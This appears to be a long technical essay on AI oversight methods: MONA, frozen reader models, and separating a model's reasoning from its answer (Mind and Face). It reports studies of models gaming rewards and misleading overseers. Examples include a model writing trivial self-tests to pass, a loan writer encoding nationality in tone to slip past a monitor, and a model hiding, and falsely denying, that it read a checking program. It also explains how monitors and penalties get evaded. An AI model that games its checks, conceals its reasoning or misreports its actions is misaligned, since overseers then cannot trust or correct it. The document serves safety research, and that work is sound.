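MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is a training method that deletes the outcome reward from earlier steps and replaces it with a judgement. A step here ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. At step i the agent is in state s_i and takes action a_i. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximize

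r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ_{j>i} γ^{j−i} r(s_j, a_j)]

The sum covers all later rewards, and γ is a discount that makes distant ones count for less. Myopic training keeps only the first term, which is the same as setting γ to zero. An agent trained this way has no reason to do preparatory work, such as writing an accurate summary, unless someone rewards the work itself. MONA therefore adds an approval term:

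r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

The training program changes only slightly. It still collects whole episodes, but then cuts them into single-step episodes, adds the judge's approval to each one, and runs an ordinary policy gradient. In a pipeline with a writer and a reader, the writer learns from the judge's score and the reader from the outcome.

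Steven Byrnes's sceptical essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* discussed much the same proposal before it was called MONA, and Byrnes added "MONA" to its title in 2025. A commenter asked whether MONA just meant using process-based feedback and no outcomes, and one of the researchers replied that it also meant not passing rewards backward in time. As Farquhar and colleagues use the terms, a developer can give process feedback and still pass rewards backward.

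They combine the method with a monitor for a practical reason. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the loan experiment, Farquhar predicted that companies would find it politically difficult to release agents whose monitors kept flagging them. The companies will be tempted to train the flagged behaviour away, and under ordinary reinforcement learning that may only teach the agent to hide it.

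### The control-incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues support the method with a theorem about which things an agent has an incentive to control. The theorem uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph marks the agent's decision and the rewards that decision is meant to increase. The agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from the decision, through that thing, to one of the marked rewards.

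Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts toward the current action, so for each later step j there is a path

a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j

The agent can therefore have an incentive to control every state and reward from the present to the end of the task. In the loan pipeline, for example, the writer can gain by shaping the reader's decision. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count toward a_i. The action still affects later states, but those states don't affect any reward that counts, so the agent has a control incentive only over its current state, immediate reward and approval.

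The proof is short because the diagram already contains the key assumption, that approval doesn't depend on what happens next. If the judge sees the reader's decision before scoring the summary, an arrow runs from that decision to the approval and the incentive returns. This happened when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a frozen model's decisions.

The theorem also describes the training objective, not the trained model. Training might produce an agent with its own goals, and that agent could take an action now that commits it to a plan no overseer would approve. The actions that look best to the overseer at each step might also happen to lead to a harmful result. Farquhar and colleagues say they offer no guarantees, although they consider reaching a long-term exploit by accident much less dangerous than optimizing for one.

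Another limitation is that a single model performed both steps in their own experiments with language models, so the decision reward could still affect the summaries through feedback spillover. Experiments are needed to test whether the wording stays free of encoded reasoning.

### The loan pipeline with and without the outcome reward

To build the loan data, the researchers drew each applicant's income at random and set the expenses close to it. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English.

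Gemini 1.5 Flash served as both writer and reader. A decision earned 1 point if it matched the label and lost 1 if it didn't. The best a model could do without using nationality was to rely on cash flow, which matched the label 70% of the time, for an average score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The monitor, also a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, rated each summary from 0 to 10 for direct or indirect references to nationality, and the training program converted the rating into a penalty of up to 1 point.

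The researchers trained one set of models with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, using five random seeds for each. Both sets received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the decision also counted toward the summary. The score came close to perfect with ordinary training but levelled off at about 0.4 with MONA. The monitor's average penalty fell below 0.002 in both cases, so a developer watching only the monitor would have seen no difference.

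To check that nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers switched each applicant's nationality and left everything else unchanged, including the correct label. The ordinarily trained models then scored much lower, while the MONA models scored about the same. The ordinarily trained models' summaries sometimes made a reasonable application look doubtful by dwelling on missing information, such as the applicant's credit history or the purpose of the loan. The MONA models' summaries were more neutral and tended to stay with the facts in the application.

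Because the two sets of models differed in nothing else, this is strong evidence that the outcome reward caused the encoding. It is weaker evidence that a writer can learn from judgement, because the monitor's penalty was so close to zero that a MONA writer would receive almost no training signal of its own, which is close to freezing it. The accidental reversal of the monitor's score suggested that the model would probably have avoided mentioning nationality anyway.

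The hidden content in the loan experiment was also only a single bit, Welsh or English. Passing on that bit doesn't require the hidden reasoning that Schulz and colleagues found much harder to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how MONA would perform against concealed reasoning of any length.

### Tests that the model sets for itself

In a second experiment, which gave the model more to learn, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, each pairing an input with the correct output. It then wrote a program. The reward was the share of those tests the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. A frozen model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests together covered the problem. The researchers trained on 649 problems, with ten random seeds per method, and measured true performance with separate tests that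 the model had not written.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was exploiting the arrangement heavily. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value. Its measured reward was high, but it scored poorly on the separate tests.

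The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. For the sorting problem, it called Python's sorting function. Even earlier in training, its tests were more varied than those of the ordinarily trained model. On a problem about capitalizing words, the ordinarily trained model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tried whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

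The tests lost their function as an intermediate, although this isn't encoded reasoning, since anyone can read a test that repeats ten times. They were supposed to specify what the program had to do, but under ordinary training they came to specify whatever made the program easy to write. The judge couldn't have prevented this, because a trivial test is still valid and correct. MONA prevented it because the model got no reward in the first step for making the second step easier. Models trained with MONA also tried the exploit during training but did not adopt it.

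The underlying model had already trained heavily on similar programming problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. The experiment therefore shows that the model could recover good habits under step-by-step judgement, but not that MONA can teach a strong programmer something new.

### Gaming a single step

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output instead of solving the problem in general. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in some runs, although the length penalty made it a poor strategy. Flattering a user in a single reply is another one-step exploit.

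This matters for chains of thought because a model's reasoning and answer, if written without interruption, normally form a single step, and MONA puts no boundary between them. A developer would have to divide the reasoning into smaller steps and have each one judged. A commenter on the researchers' post sketched how this might work. Human raters would compare possible next steps and mark down any leap they couldn't follow, even a correct one. For reasoning too long for a person to read, AI debaters would point out problems, such as a step that seems irrelevant and might contain a code. The proposal is sensible but untested, and it would be expensive.

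Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that an overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it could not do unacceptable damage on its own. They expect exploits within a step to be easier to detect than exploits spread over several. That seems right for the programming task, where a long list of special cases is obvious to anyone who opens the program. It is less clear for text, because the change of tone in the loan summaries also fits within one step. In that case, MONA removes the reason to change the tone.

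### Gaming the judge

Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control its own approval, so it may learn to impress the judge instead of doing useful work. A commenter raised this objection about agents that operate a computer. One of the researchers answered that the overseer could see the agent's history and the immediate result of each click, so would be unlikely to approve the same mistake repeatedly. On this view, the agent might be somewhat inefficient but not useless. Another commenter argued that a person's approval is easier to exploit at the end of a week-long task than after a single step. Both replies are reasonable for agents weaker than their overseers, but they have little bearing on stronger ones.

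Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing the approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to estimate how useful the action is, assuming the agent will continue the task, and they describe their main experiments as using this kind of approval.

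Using a better forecaster for the estimate allows more ambitious plans but can lead training to reward a code again. If the bank scored its summaries with a prediction market, traders might notice that the summaries reveal nationality and bet that the resulting decisions will earn a high reward. The bank would then reward the code without knowing it existed. The method at the far end of the ranking is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the overseer plays out the whole task and scores the result.

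The result also depends on what the judge can see. The loan monitor read only the summary, so it could not favour a gloomy tone for English applicants in particular. A judge who also read the application could, perhaps because of a stereotype, and MONA would teach the writer to follow that preference. The reader, which does learn from outcomes, could then learn what the tone implies. But a judge who never sees the application can't check whether the summary is accurate. I would split the work between two judges, one checking the facts against the application and the other reading only the summary for tone and emphasis, though no published experiment has tried this.

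### Good strategies that no judge would approve

Approval based on foresight rules out some excellent strategies along with the harmful ones. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert observers thought it was a mistake and understood its value only after the game. A judge scoring each move would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to discover it.

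The agent can still do more than imitate its judge, because recognizing a good action is often easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If approval equals the future reward an expert would be expected to earn after the action, the best MONA policy does at least as well as the expert from every state. It can do better because at each step it takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval, which may not be the action the expert would have chosen. The proof assumes exact approval and perfect optimization.

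In January 2025, the researchers advised developers not to use MONA on current systems, because developers could still detect and patch reward hacking and MONA would probably lower measured performance. That advice looks weaker after the Gemini 4 Argon report, in which training pressure on the reasoning made a model mention its reward hacks less often. A developer who insists on training against a monitor has good reason to at least avoid using the outcome reward to train the text the monitor reads.

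### Follow-up work

Follow-up experiments have been few and small. The main one, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), uses the third and simplest task from the original paper. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then score with both. In the original paper, the agent was more likely to learn this trick the further ahead it was allowed to optimize. MONA training also removed the trick from an agent that had always used it. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't merely keep it from discovering the exploit.

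Heath examined the original team's released data and confirmed the published difference between the two agents. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of games, and the one trained with MONA never did. This checks the analysis but does not independently replicate the experiment, because the figures come from the original runs.

The new part of the study replaced the exact approval signal with a learned one, as any real application would have to. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the exploit, then used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath attributes the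 low figure to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little opportunity to exploit the camera. Heath ran most configurations only once.

Heath did not attempt the loan or test-writing tasks, so the evidence that MONA prevents hidden messages in text appears to come from a single team. Most of that team has moved on to other work. Other researchers could rebuild the loan data from the description in the paper, but they would have to supply their own training procedure because parts of the original are proprietary.

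## Freezing the reader while the writer is trained

MONA protects a writer by withholding the outcome reward from it. A developer who wants the writer to keep learning from outcomes could freeze the reader instead. Sometimes the developer has to freeze it, because the reader is a commercial model that they can query but not train. Freezing the reader may prevent a private code from developing if both modules have to learn it, but the writer can still exploit whatever already influences the reader.

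### A frozen decision maker in the loan pipeline

Farquhar and colleagues ran into this problem when they changed how they scored the loan summaries. In their main MONA experiment, the approval came from a model that rated the summary itself. In the variant, a frozen model read the summary and accepted or rejected the applicant, and the reward for that decision became the approval. The writer was still trained one step at a time, so it could not increase its reward by coordinating with its own later steps, only by changing what the frozen model did.

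The writer quickly learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the sentiment of the summary. The researchers repeated their test of switching nationalities and found that the loan decisions depended on nationality. The frozen reader had never learned that a gloomy summary meant an English applicant, but it already tended to refuse applicants who sounded risky, and the writer made English applicants sound risky. The decision prompt warns that the summary may contain opinion or commentary and tells the reader to make its own decision from the facts, but this did not stop the tone from influencing the decisions.

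A human reader could be influenced in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who personally finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and bases approval on the result. This rules out any exploit that the overseer would almost never complete. But the writer can still learn to nudge the overseer into unknowingly completing an exploit, as a loan officer might after reading a slanted summary.

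### Codes with and without coordination

In the original loan experiment, the same model wrote the summaries and made the decisions. To see how much its success depended on training for both steps, Farquhar and colleagues also gave the summaries to a separate, frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model. They compared the reward from the frozen model's decisions with the reward from the trained model's own decisions:

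learned decision advantage = (R_trained − R_frozen) / R_trained

If the advantage is near zero, a model that never trained with the writer can use the summaries about as well as one that did. A high advantage means the trained reader has learned something important about how to use them.

Under ordinary training, the advantage began low and gradually rose to about the MONA model's level of roughly 50%. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the model first exploited the base model's existing habits, which took little coordination, and later found a better strategy in which the decision step had learned to decode nationality, making the summaries less useful to the frozen model. Freezing the reader would have blocked the later strategy but not the earlier one.

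The ordinarily trained model finished close to the maximum reward of 1, so an advantage of 50% leaves the frozen reader with a reward of about 0.5, or 75% correct decisions. A system that ignores nationality can earn at most 0.4. So even after the model had moved to the coordinated strategy, its summaries probably still revealed some information about nationality to a reader that had never trained with it. But the margin is thin, and both inputs to this estimate are approximate.

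The advantage is easy to misinterpret on its own, because a high value can come from a more skilful reader, a private code or both. The MONA model reached the same 50% with neutral summaries because its decision step had learned to make better use of the legitimate facts. By the same arithmetic, the frozen reader earned only about 0.2 from those summaries, or 60% correct. Only a test such as switching the nationality can separate the two causes.

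### How far a writer can push a fixed reader

The damage a writer can do depends on how strongly the frozen reader reacts to differences that a person would consider irrelevant. In the two-phrasing example, one such reaction raised the score only from 0.50 to 0.55. But a real summary gives the writer many choices of phrasing, and their effects can add up.

Suppose a reader starts out undecided about an applicant, and a summary has twenty places where the writer can choose between two equivalent wordings. Each choice shifts the log-odds of acceptance up or down by 0.1. A single choice can raise the probability of acceptance from 50% to 52.5%, which would be hard to notice in a test. Twenty choices in the same direction move it to 88% or 12%, so the writer can produce either decision 88% of the time without using any odd phrases. The effects of real wording choices won't add up this exactly,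 but a reader isn't safe just because each phrase has a small effect.

A KL penalty for departing from the original writer's text works better when the reader is frozen. In that case the expected reward Q(x,z) for each input x and text z stays fixed, and the writer that best trades reward against a penalty of weight β is

W*(z|x) ∝ W₀(z|x) exp(Q(x,z)/β)

where W₀ is the original writer. If Q varies by at most R from one text to another, the divergence between the new writer and the original can't exceed R²/(8β²) nats. This also limits the hidden information, provided that the original writer wasn't already leaking it. With R and β both at 0.1, the limit is 0.125 nats, or about 0.18 bits. If the reader could also train, R might grow to 1 as it learned the code, and the limit would rise to 12.5 nats, far more than the writer needs to convey one decision.

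Freezing the reader thus lets a developer make the code as faint as desired by raising β, which a penalty on the writer alone can't do under joint training. But a very sensitive reader may require a large β. In the example with twenty choices, the expected reward already varies by 0.76, so guaranteeing a limit of 0.1 nats would take a β of about 0.85, which would also suppress most useful changes to the writing. Farquhar and colleagues add that divergence from the original model has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise, and that a developer who can't detect an exploit will struggle to choose the right strength for the penalty.

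### Fixed partners in negotiation and captioning

Researchers froze the reader to preserve language well before they worried about oversight. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate in English over how to divide a set of books, hats and balls. Neither agent had access to what the items were worth to the other. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues. One then trained by reinforcement learning while its partner stayed fixed, because the researchers had found that updating both agents led them away from human language. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they also gave the learning agent one update on human dialogues, so the frozen partner was not the only thing keeping the language intact.

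| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's score against the fixed model | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Fixed model's score | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Agent's score against people | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| People's score | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Negotiations with people that ended in a deal | 76.5% | 67.3% |
| Perplexity on human messages | 5.47 | 5.86 |

The small rise in perplexity suggests that the agent's language stayed close to human language, and some of that rise may reflect a change of strategy. But most of what the agent had learned worked only on its training partner. People were less willing to accept its terms, and a failed negotiation scored zero for both sides. Freezing the partner can help keep messages in English, but it doesn't prevent deception. Lewis and colleagues also saw agents feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so they could later concede it.

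*Know your audience* (Singh, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used two frozen readers to train an image-captioning model, rewarding it when one reader could pick out the right image from its caption and the other could not. Both readers were the same pretrained model, but the second saw altered images. The researchers also froze most of the captioning model, training only a small adapter between its image encoder and its language model.

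When the second listener saw photographs in black and white, the writer switched from captions like "person in front of a bicycle" to ones like "red and white". The share of captions that mentioned a colour rose from about 3% to 99%. Training with only one listener did not produce this change. The captions mostly remained ordinary English, although Singh and colleagues noticed poorer language in some runs and suggested adding a KL penalty.

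A pipeline that rewards its writer for informing a frozen reader, and penalizes it when a frozen monitor flags its output, has much the same structure. The writer has an incentive to find whatever the reader picks up and the monitor misses. Freezing both models prevents their own training from widening that gap, but it also keeps the gap fixed while the writer searches for it. In the captions, anyone could see that the writer had switched to colour. In the loan pipeline, the reader picked up on tone, which the monitor's instructions did not cover.

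### Prompts written for fixed models

Freezing the reader does not guarantee that the writer's text will be readable. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to write prompts of two or five tokens for frozen language models, with the models' performance as the reward. One of the resulting prompts, for changing the sentiment of a review, was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Across seven text classification tasks, the five-token prompts gave an average accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by hand. Since the readers were not trained, they must already have been responsive to gibberish.

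Deng and colleagues then restricted the writer to fluent prompts for the sentiment task. The prompts' average perplexity fell from 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving the review's content also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4. In the translation game, pushing the writer back toward English improved the results instead. Whether plain language helps or hurts seems to depend on what the reader has already learned. Deng's readers were small models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

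Newer readers do have that training, and writers trained for them seem to do better with plain advice. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu et al., 2025) trained small open models to write advice on each case for a frozen commercial model. The reward depended only on the commercial model's results. The advice was vague at first and became clear and specific. In a software task, for example, the writer learned to recommend searching files for relevant text instead of just listing them. A writer trained with GPT-4.1 mini as its reader also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%, although GPT-5.2 was not used in the training.

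That is good evidence that the tax advice worked mainly through its ordinary meaning. The writer had little reason to convey useful information any other way, since no monitor penalized it for doing so openly. But on two of three tasks that involved users' hidden preferences, the advice worked less well with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o mini, the reader used in training. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to the writer adapting its advice to what GPT-4o mini responds to.

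Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) also found, in *RLPE*, that a writer's training can carry over to other readers. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model, with no KL penalty, to write prompts for the frozen model gpt-oss-20b. The trained writer's prompts raised the reader's accuracy on a set of puzzles by 16.8 points. The researchers report that its prompts also improved the performance of models six times larger than gpt-oss-20b and models from different families.

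This transfer suggests that the prompts don't depend on a code that only the training reader understands, but training lasted just 50 steps, so a code had little time to develop. Failure with a new reader wouldn't prove that a prompt had a hidden meaning. The writer sees ten of the training reader's attempts at the puzzles, marked right or wrong, and writes instructions to correct that reader's mistakes. A different model makes different mistakes, so the same instructions may be useless or distracting.

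Some developers use a frozen reader to improve reasoning text directly. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) describes a model that explains which of two images people would prefer. A frozen listener reads the explanation without the final answer, and the model earns extra reward if the listener gives the correct image a probability above one half. The method improved accuracy, including on unfamiliar data. It is a doubtful defence against encoded reasoning because it rewards anything in the explanation that moves the listener toward the right answer, whether or not a person would recognize it as a reason.

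### Several frozen readers and an unseen one

If a writer exploits one reader's peculiarities, an obvious remedy is to train the writer with several readers. Wang, White and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, using a game in which a writer describes one of three images of coloured shapes and a frozen reader has to pick out that image. They first trained writers with a single reader, giving some a vocabulary of 15 tokens and others about 51,000, and then tried the writers' messages on readers that had been trained separately. The accuracies below are for new games, where guessing would score 33%.

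| Writer's vocabulary | Accuracy with training reader | Accuracy with unseen readers | Share of tokens that belong to the game's own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, the writer developed what amounts to a private code, even though its reader never changed. The reader had learned from sensible descriptions such as "blue circle", but it also gave confident answers to strings unlike anything in its training, and the writer found some that happened to produce the right answers. Only the writer had to learn this code, which contradicts the intuition behind freezing the reader. However, this writer did not start with English, so a pretrained writer would probably be less likely to end up so far from it.

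Wang and colleagues next trained the writer against the average judgement of up to 30 readers, each with its own training data and random starting point. These readers agreed about ordinary descriptions but disagreed about strange ones, so their average judgement was suitably uncertain when the writer produced nonsense. With 30 readers, the gap in accuracy between training readers and unseen readers closed, but the share of tokens from the game's language rose from 1% to only 48%. They also tried imitating a population with less compute by randomly disabling parts of a single reader, which did not help.

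Suppose the summary with twenty choices of wording is written for a population of 30 readers, and each choice shifts each reader's log-odds by 0.1 in a direction unrelated to the other readers' shifts. The writer's best policy is to pick the wording that pushes most readers toward the target decision. Its average influence then falls from a log-odds shift of 2 to about 0.29, and it gets the target decision 57% of the time, down from 88%. If all 30 readers react in the same direction, the figure stays at 88%. Adding readers makes individual quirks harder to exploit but doesn't protect against habits the readers share, so 30 closely related models may protect little better than one.

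Language models, which learn from similar text, often share habits. The gibberish prompts that Deng and colleagues found kept much of their effect when transferred between RoBERTa and GPT-2, although those models are trained differently. Prompts learned on smaller models often worked as well or better on larger ones. A developer who tested such a prompt only on a reader model that wasn't used to train it could have wrongly concluded that the prompt was sound.

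Success with an unseen reader shows that the text works for another model, but not that a person would understand it in the same way. The test is more informative if the unseen reader comes from a different model family and the developer doesn't use its scores to choose between writers, since using them that way would make it another training reader. In the loan pipeline, even a varied group of readers probably wouldn't have stopped the text from conveying nationality, because they would all have responded to its tone.

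## Separating reasoning from answering by weights or by gradients

A reasoning model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and to read it when answering, so a developer can't freeze the reader without freezing the writer. MONA doesn't help either, because it treats an unbroken chain of thought and its answer as a single step. The developer can still split the model in two, so that the reasoning and the answer come from separate weights, or keep one model and restrict what each training update can change.

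OpenAI has used a simpler rule of scoring only the output. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company put no direct optimization pressure on these models' chains of thought, partly so that developers could monitor them. As a result, the reasoning can contain hallucinations and language that breaks OpenAI's policies, and the card advises developers to filter or summarize it before showing it to users. The rule protects the reasoning only if optimization pressure on the output does not carry over to the reasoning.

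### Mind and Face

Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a stronger separation. One model, the Mind, works through the problem in a chain of thought. A second model, the Face, reads that reasoning and writes the reply to the user. Training that makes replies polite, popular or safe-looking changes only the Face, so it doesn't reward the Mind for making its reasoning presentable. The pair was originally called Shoggoth and Face, after a meme that depicts a language model as a monster in a smiling mask. Kokotajlo also wanted a paraphraser, another model that rewords the reasoning to disrupt any message encoded in its wording.

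Kokotajlo's purpose was to let developers read the model's thoughts, notice when their alignment methods had failed, and try again. He did not expect this to give a model good values. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a company does roughly this. It trains a model to think in English without rewarding thoughts that look nice, adds paraphrasers, and for large tasks uses separate copies to make, explain and carry out the plans. The new model speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for its less transparent predecessor. Judging by these fictional figures, Kokotajlo's team seems to have expected transparency to make a model much less useful for AI research.

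Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who debated the proposal online, liked it as a science experiment but not as a safety method for deployed systems. He compared it to a canary in a coal mine. Developers leave the reasoning untrained for good behaviour so that any deception will show there, and they plan to discard a model that shows it. Demski doubted that they would discard it, because a company with a valuable model might find reasons why the deception it had observed wasn't so bad.

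Demski also pointed out that training still shapes the Mind. Nobody rewards the Mind for deceiving, but if the Face learns to deceive, training will reward the Mind for thoughts that help the Face do it. If the developer later discards the Face and trains the Mind to be honest, some of the Mind's deceptive habits would disappear, but others might continue undetected. Demski had doubts about the paraphraser too. It would have to vary its wording enough to scramble patterns that people can't see, without being vulnerable to those patterns itself.

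One participant replied that the Face could be a much weaker model, unable to scheme without the Mind's written help. Demski answered that the two could still scheme cleverly together, and that using the pair to train later models would be as dangerous as using a single deceptive model. These objections are mostly about what a developer does after finding deception, and they don't undermine the argument that separate models would make deception easier to find. Demski accepted that a lie detector that works only sometimes is better than none.

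Keeping presentation pressure away from the Mind removes one incentive to hide things, but the Mind and the Face could still develop a private code if both learn from whether the final answer is correct. They would then be training jointly, like the pairs in the translation game. A developer could reduce this risk by training the Face on a fixed collection of reasoning and then freezing it while the Mind trains.

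### Penalties that spread from the output to the reasoning

Marks, Drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, tested whether a penalty on the output affects only the output. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, on text puzzles. The model earned one point for a correct answer. In some runs it lost a fixed amount each time its output contained a particular word, up to a maximum. In others, GPT-4.1 mini judged the output and set the penalty. The chain of thought was never scored.

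The first puzzle described several objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and reported which ones activated a detector. The model had to work out whether a new object would activate the detector, then answer with a short explanation. The researchers penalized the word "detector" in the explanation, and the model used the word less in its reasoning too. In one run, which the researchers picked for its clear effect, the word disappeared from the reasoning.

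In the second puzzle, the model had to find the size of the largest island of 1s in a grid of 0s and 1s. It could run commands in a terminal and had to submit its answer to a checking program. The researchers had secretly altered the correct answer stored in that program, so a correct count always failed. To pass, the model had to read the stored answer or edit the program.

When the researchers penalized "ground truth", the program's name for the stored answer, the phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning, but the model solved the task just as often. It mostly called the number "the answer" instead. Tomek Korbak commented that a model can avoid a single word by lowering that word's probability everywhere, but that this would not work for more complicated concealment.

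The judge's penalty is therefore more informative. GPT-4.1 mini read the model's explanation of each command, with the command removed, and decided whether the model was talking about reading the checking program. Early in training, the model openly reported the stored answer in its reasoning. Later, it often worked through the grid again and didn't mention the program. In some outputs, the model claimed that it couldn't see the code, although it read the code in the same turn.

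The model passed 82.6% of the time with the judge's penalty and 93.8% without it. When the researchers applied the same judge to the reasoning, without training on the result, the average penalty was about 0.13 in the penalized runs and 0.32 in the others. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind doubted that this was alarming, because the cheating took little or no reasoning, every case required cheating, and the researchers had designed the penalty to encourage concealment. The lower pass rate might mean that such penalties are uncompetitive, or that they partly discourage the bad behaviour.

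Marks replied that the word penalties were the first ones the team had tried, though the judge's prompt had taken a few attempts. One longer run, with 40,000 episodes instead of 10,000, also weakened the argument about competitiveness. The penalty on the reasoning fell to 0.05 while the pass rate rose to 87%, so at least in that run, more training made the model more successful and its reasoning less revealing.

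None of this is steganography, because "the answer" is an ordinary phrase, and in the judge runs the model only left out where its number came from. It could leave this out because the terminal's output stayed in its context, so it could copy the number. To find out whether output penalties can also produce a code, researchers would need a task that the model can't do without writing down its reasoning. A commenter suggested a chain of detectors in which the last one responds only to certain combinations of the others. Marks and colleagues expected a demonstration of steganography from output penalties to be hard to produce.

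### Shared weights and conditioning

Marks and colleagues proposed two causes for this feedback spillover, and each calls for its own remedy. Let r_task be the reward for the correct answer and r_pen the penalty, written as a negative number. Let g_z be the gradient of the log-probability of the reasoning and g_y the gradient of the log-probability of the output. An ordinary policy-gradient update is then proportional to

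(r_task + r_pen)(g_z + g_y)

Shared weights cause spillover through the term r_pen g_y. This term is meant to change how the model writes its output, but the model uses the same weights to write its reasoning, so if it learns to sound safe in its output, it may start to sound safe in its reasoning too.

Spillover occurs through r_pen g_z because the output is conditioned on the reasoning. Reasoning that mentions the checking program makes the output more likely to mention it too. Candid reasoning therefore leads to more penalties on average, and the update makes it less likely. This would happen even if the parts that produce the reasoning and the output shared no weights.

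| | One model | Separate Mind and Face |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty included in the reasoning's update | Both causes | Conditioning only |
| Penalty removed from the reasoning's update | Shared weights only | Neither cause directly |

Marks and colleagues tested a simplified Mind and Face in which the full reward trained both models. This separation is weaker than the one Kokotajlo proposed, because the penalty still reached the Mind. On the detector puzzle, separate weights sometimes preserved the penalized word in the reasoning, but results varied a lot from run to run. On the island puzzle, in five of ten runs, "ground truth" appeared more often than in the single-model penalty runs. The researchers call this some positive evidence, but it is thin, and the results they describe for separate weights come from word penalties, the less realistic kind of penalty.

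One of the researchers took the remaining spillover as a sign that conditioning was also at work, and suggested removing the penalty from the reasoning's update:

r_task g_z + (r_task + r_pen) g_y

With separate models, the first term trains the Mind and the second trains the Face, so the Mind learns only from whether the pair completed the task. The research note did not test this combination, although it is much closer to the original proposal.

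An invented example shows how conditioning affects a separate Mind. Suppose the Mind can reason candidly or silently about a forbidden shortcut, and the Mind and Face together complete the task 90% of the time either way. The Face mentions the shortcut in 60% of replies after candid reasoning and 10% after silent reasoning. If completing the task adds 1 to the reward and each mention subtracts 0.5, the average reward is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for candid reasoning and 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 for silent reasoning, so training teaches the Mind to be silent about the shortcut.

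If the Face later learns never to mention the shortcut, both kinds of reasoning earn 0.9, so the pressure on the Mind stops, but nothing makes its reasoning candid again. A developer could avoid some of the damage by freezing the Mind until the Face has learned to avoid the penalty. Removing the penalty from the Mind's update is simpler, since both kinds of reasoning then earn 0.9 from the start.

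Even then, the penalty could affect the Mind indirectly. It might teach the Face to avoid taking the shortcut whenever the Mind has written about it openly. The pair would then complete fewer tasks when the Mind mentions the shortcut, so the task reward alone would favour leaving it out of the reasoning. This is easy enough to check by comparing the pair's success rates with and without such mentions throughout training.

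Spillover might also be weaker in models larger than Qwen3-4B, the only one the researchers tested. Qwen3-4B may hardly distinguish its reasoning from its output, and if so, a penalty on one would affect both. Korbak expected spillover to shrink with model size and with more training on reasoning, and suggested giving reasoning and output separate vocabularies. Separate weights would also not protect against accidental grading of the reasoning, the problem that Redwood Research reviewed at OpenAI.

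### The price of a second model

A Mind and a Face take up more memory than one model because the computer has to hold both sets of weights. They also duplicate some computation. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed, but the Face can't reuse the Mind's, so it has to process the prompt and the whole chain of thought itself before it can write anything.

In the island puzzle with the judge's penalty, runs with two models of equal size took 30% longer than ordinary runs for the same number of episodes, though the researchers had not tried to optimize the two-model runs. They estimated that the design needs at most twice the compute of a single model, because at worst the developer could run both models on every token and keep only the output of the one whose turn it is. A smaller Face would reduce the compute needed, and it may not need to be as capable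 as the Mind, since it only has to turn finished reasoning into a reply.

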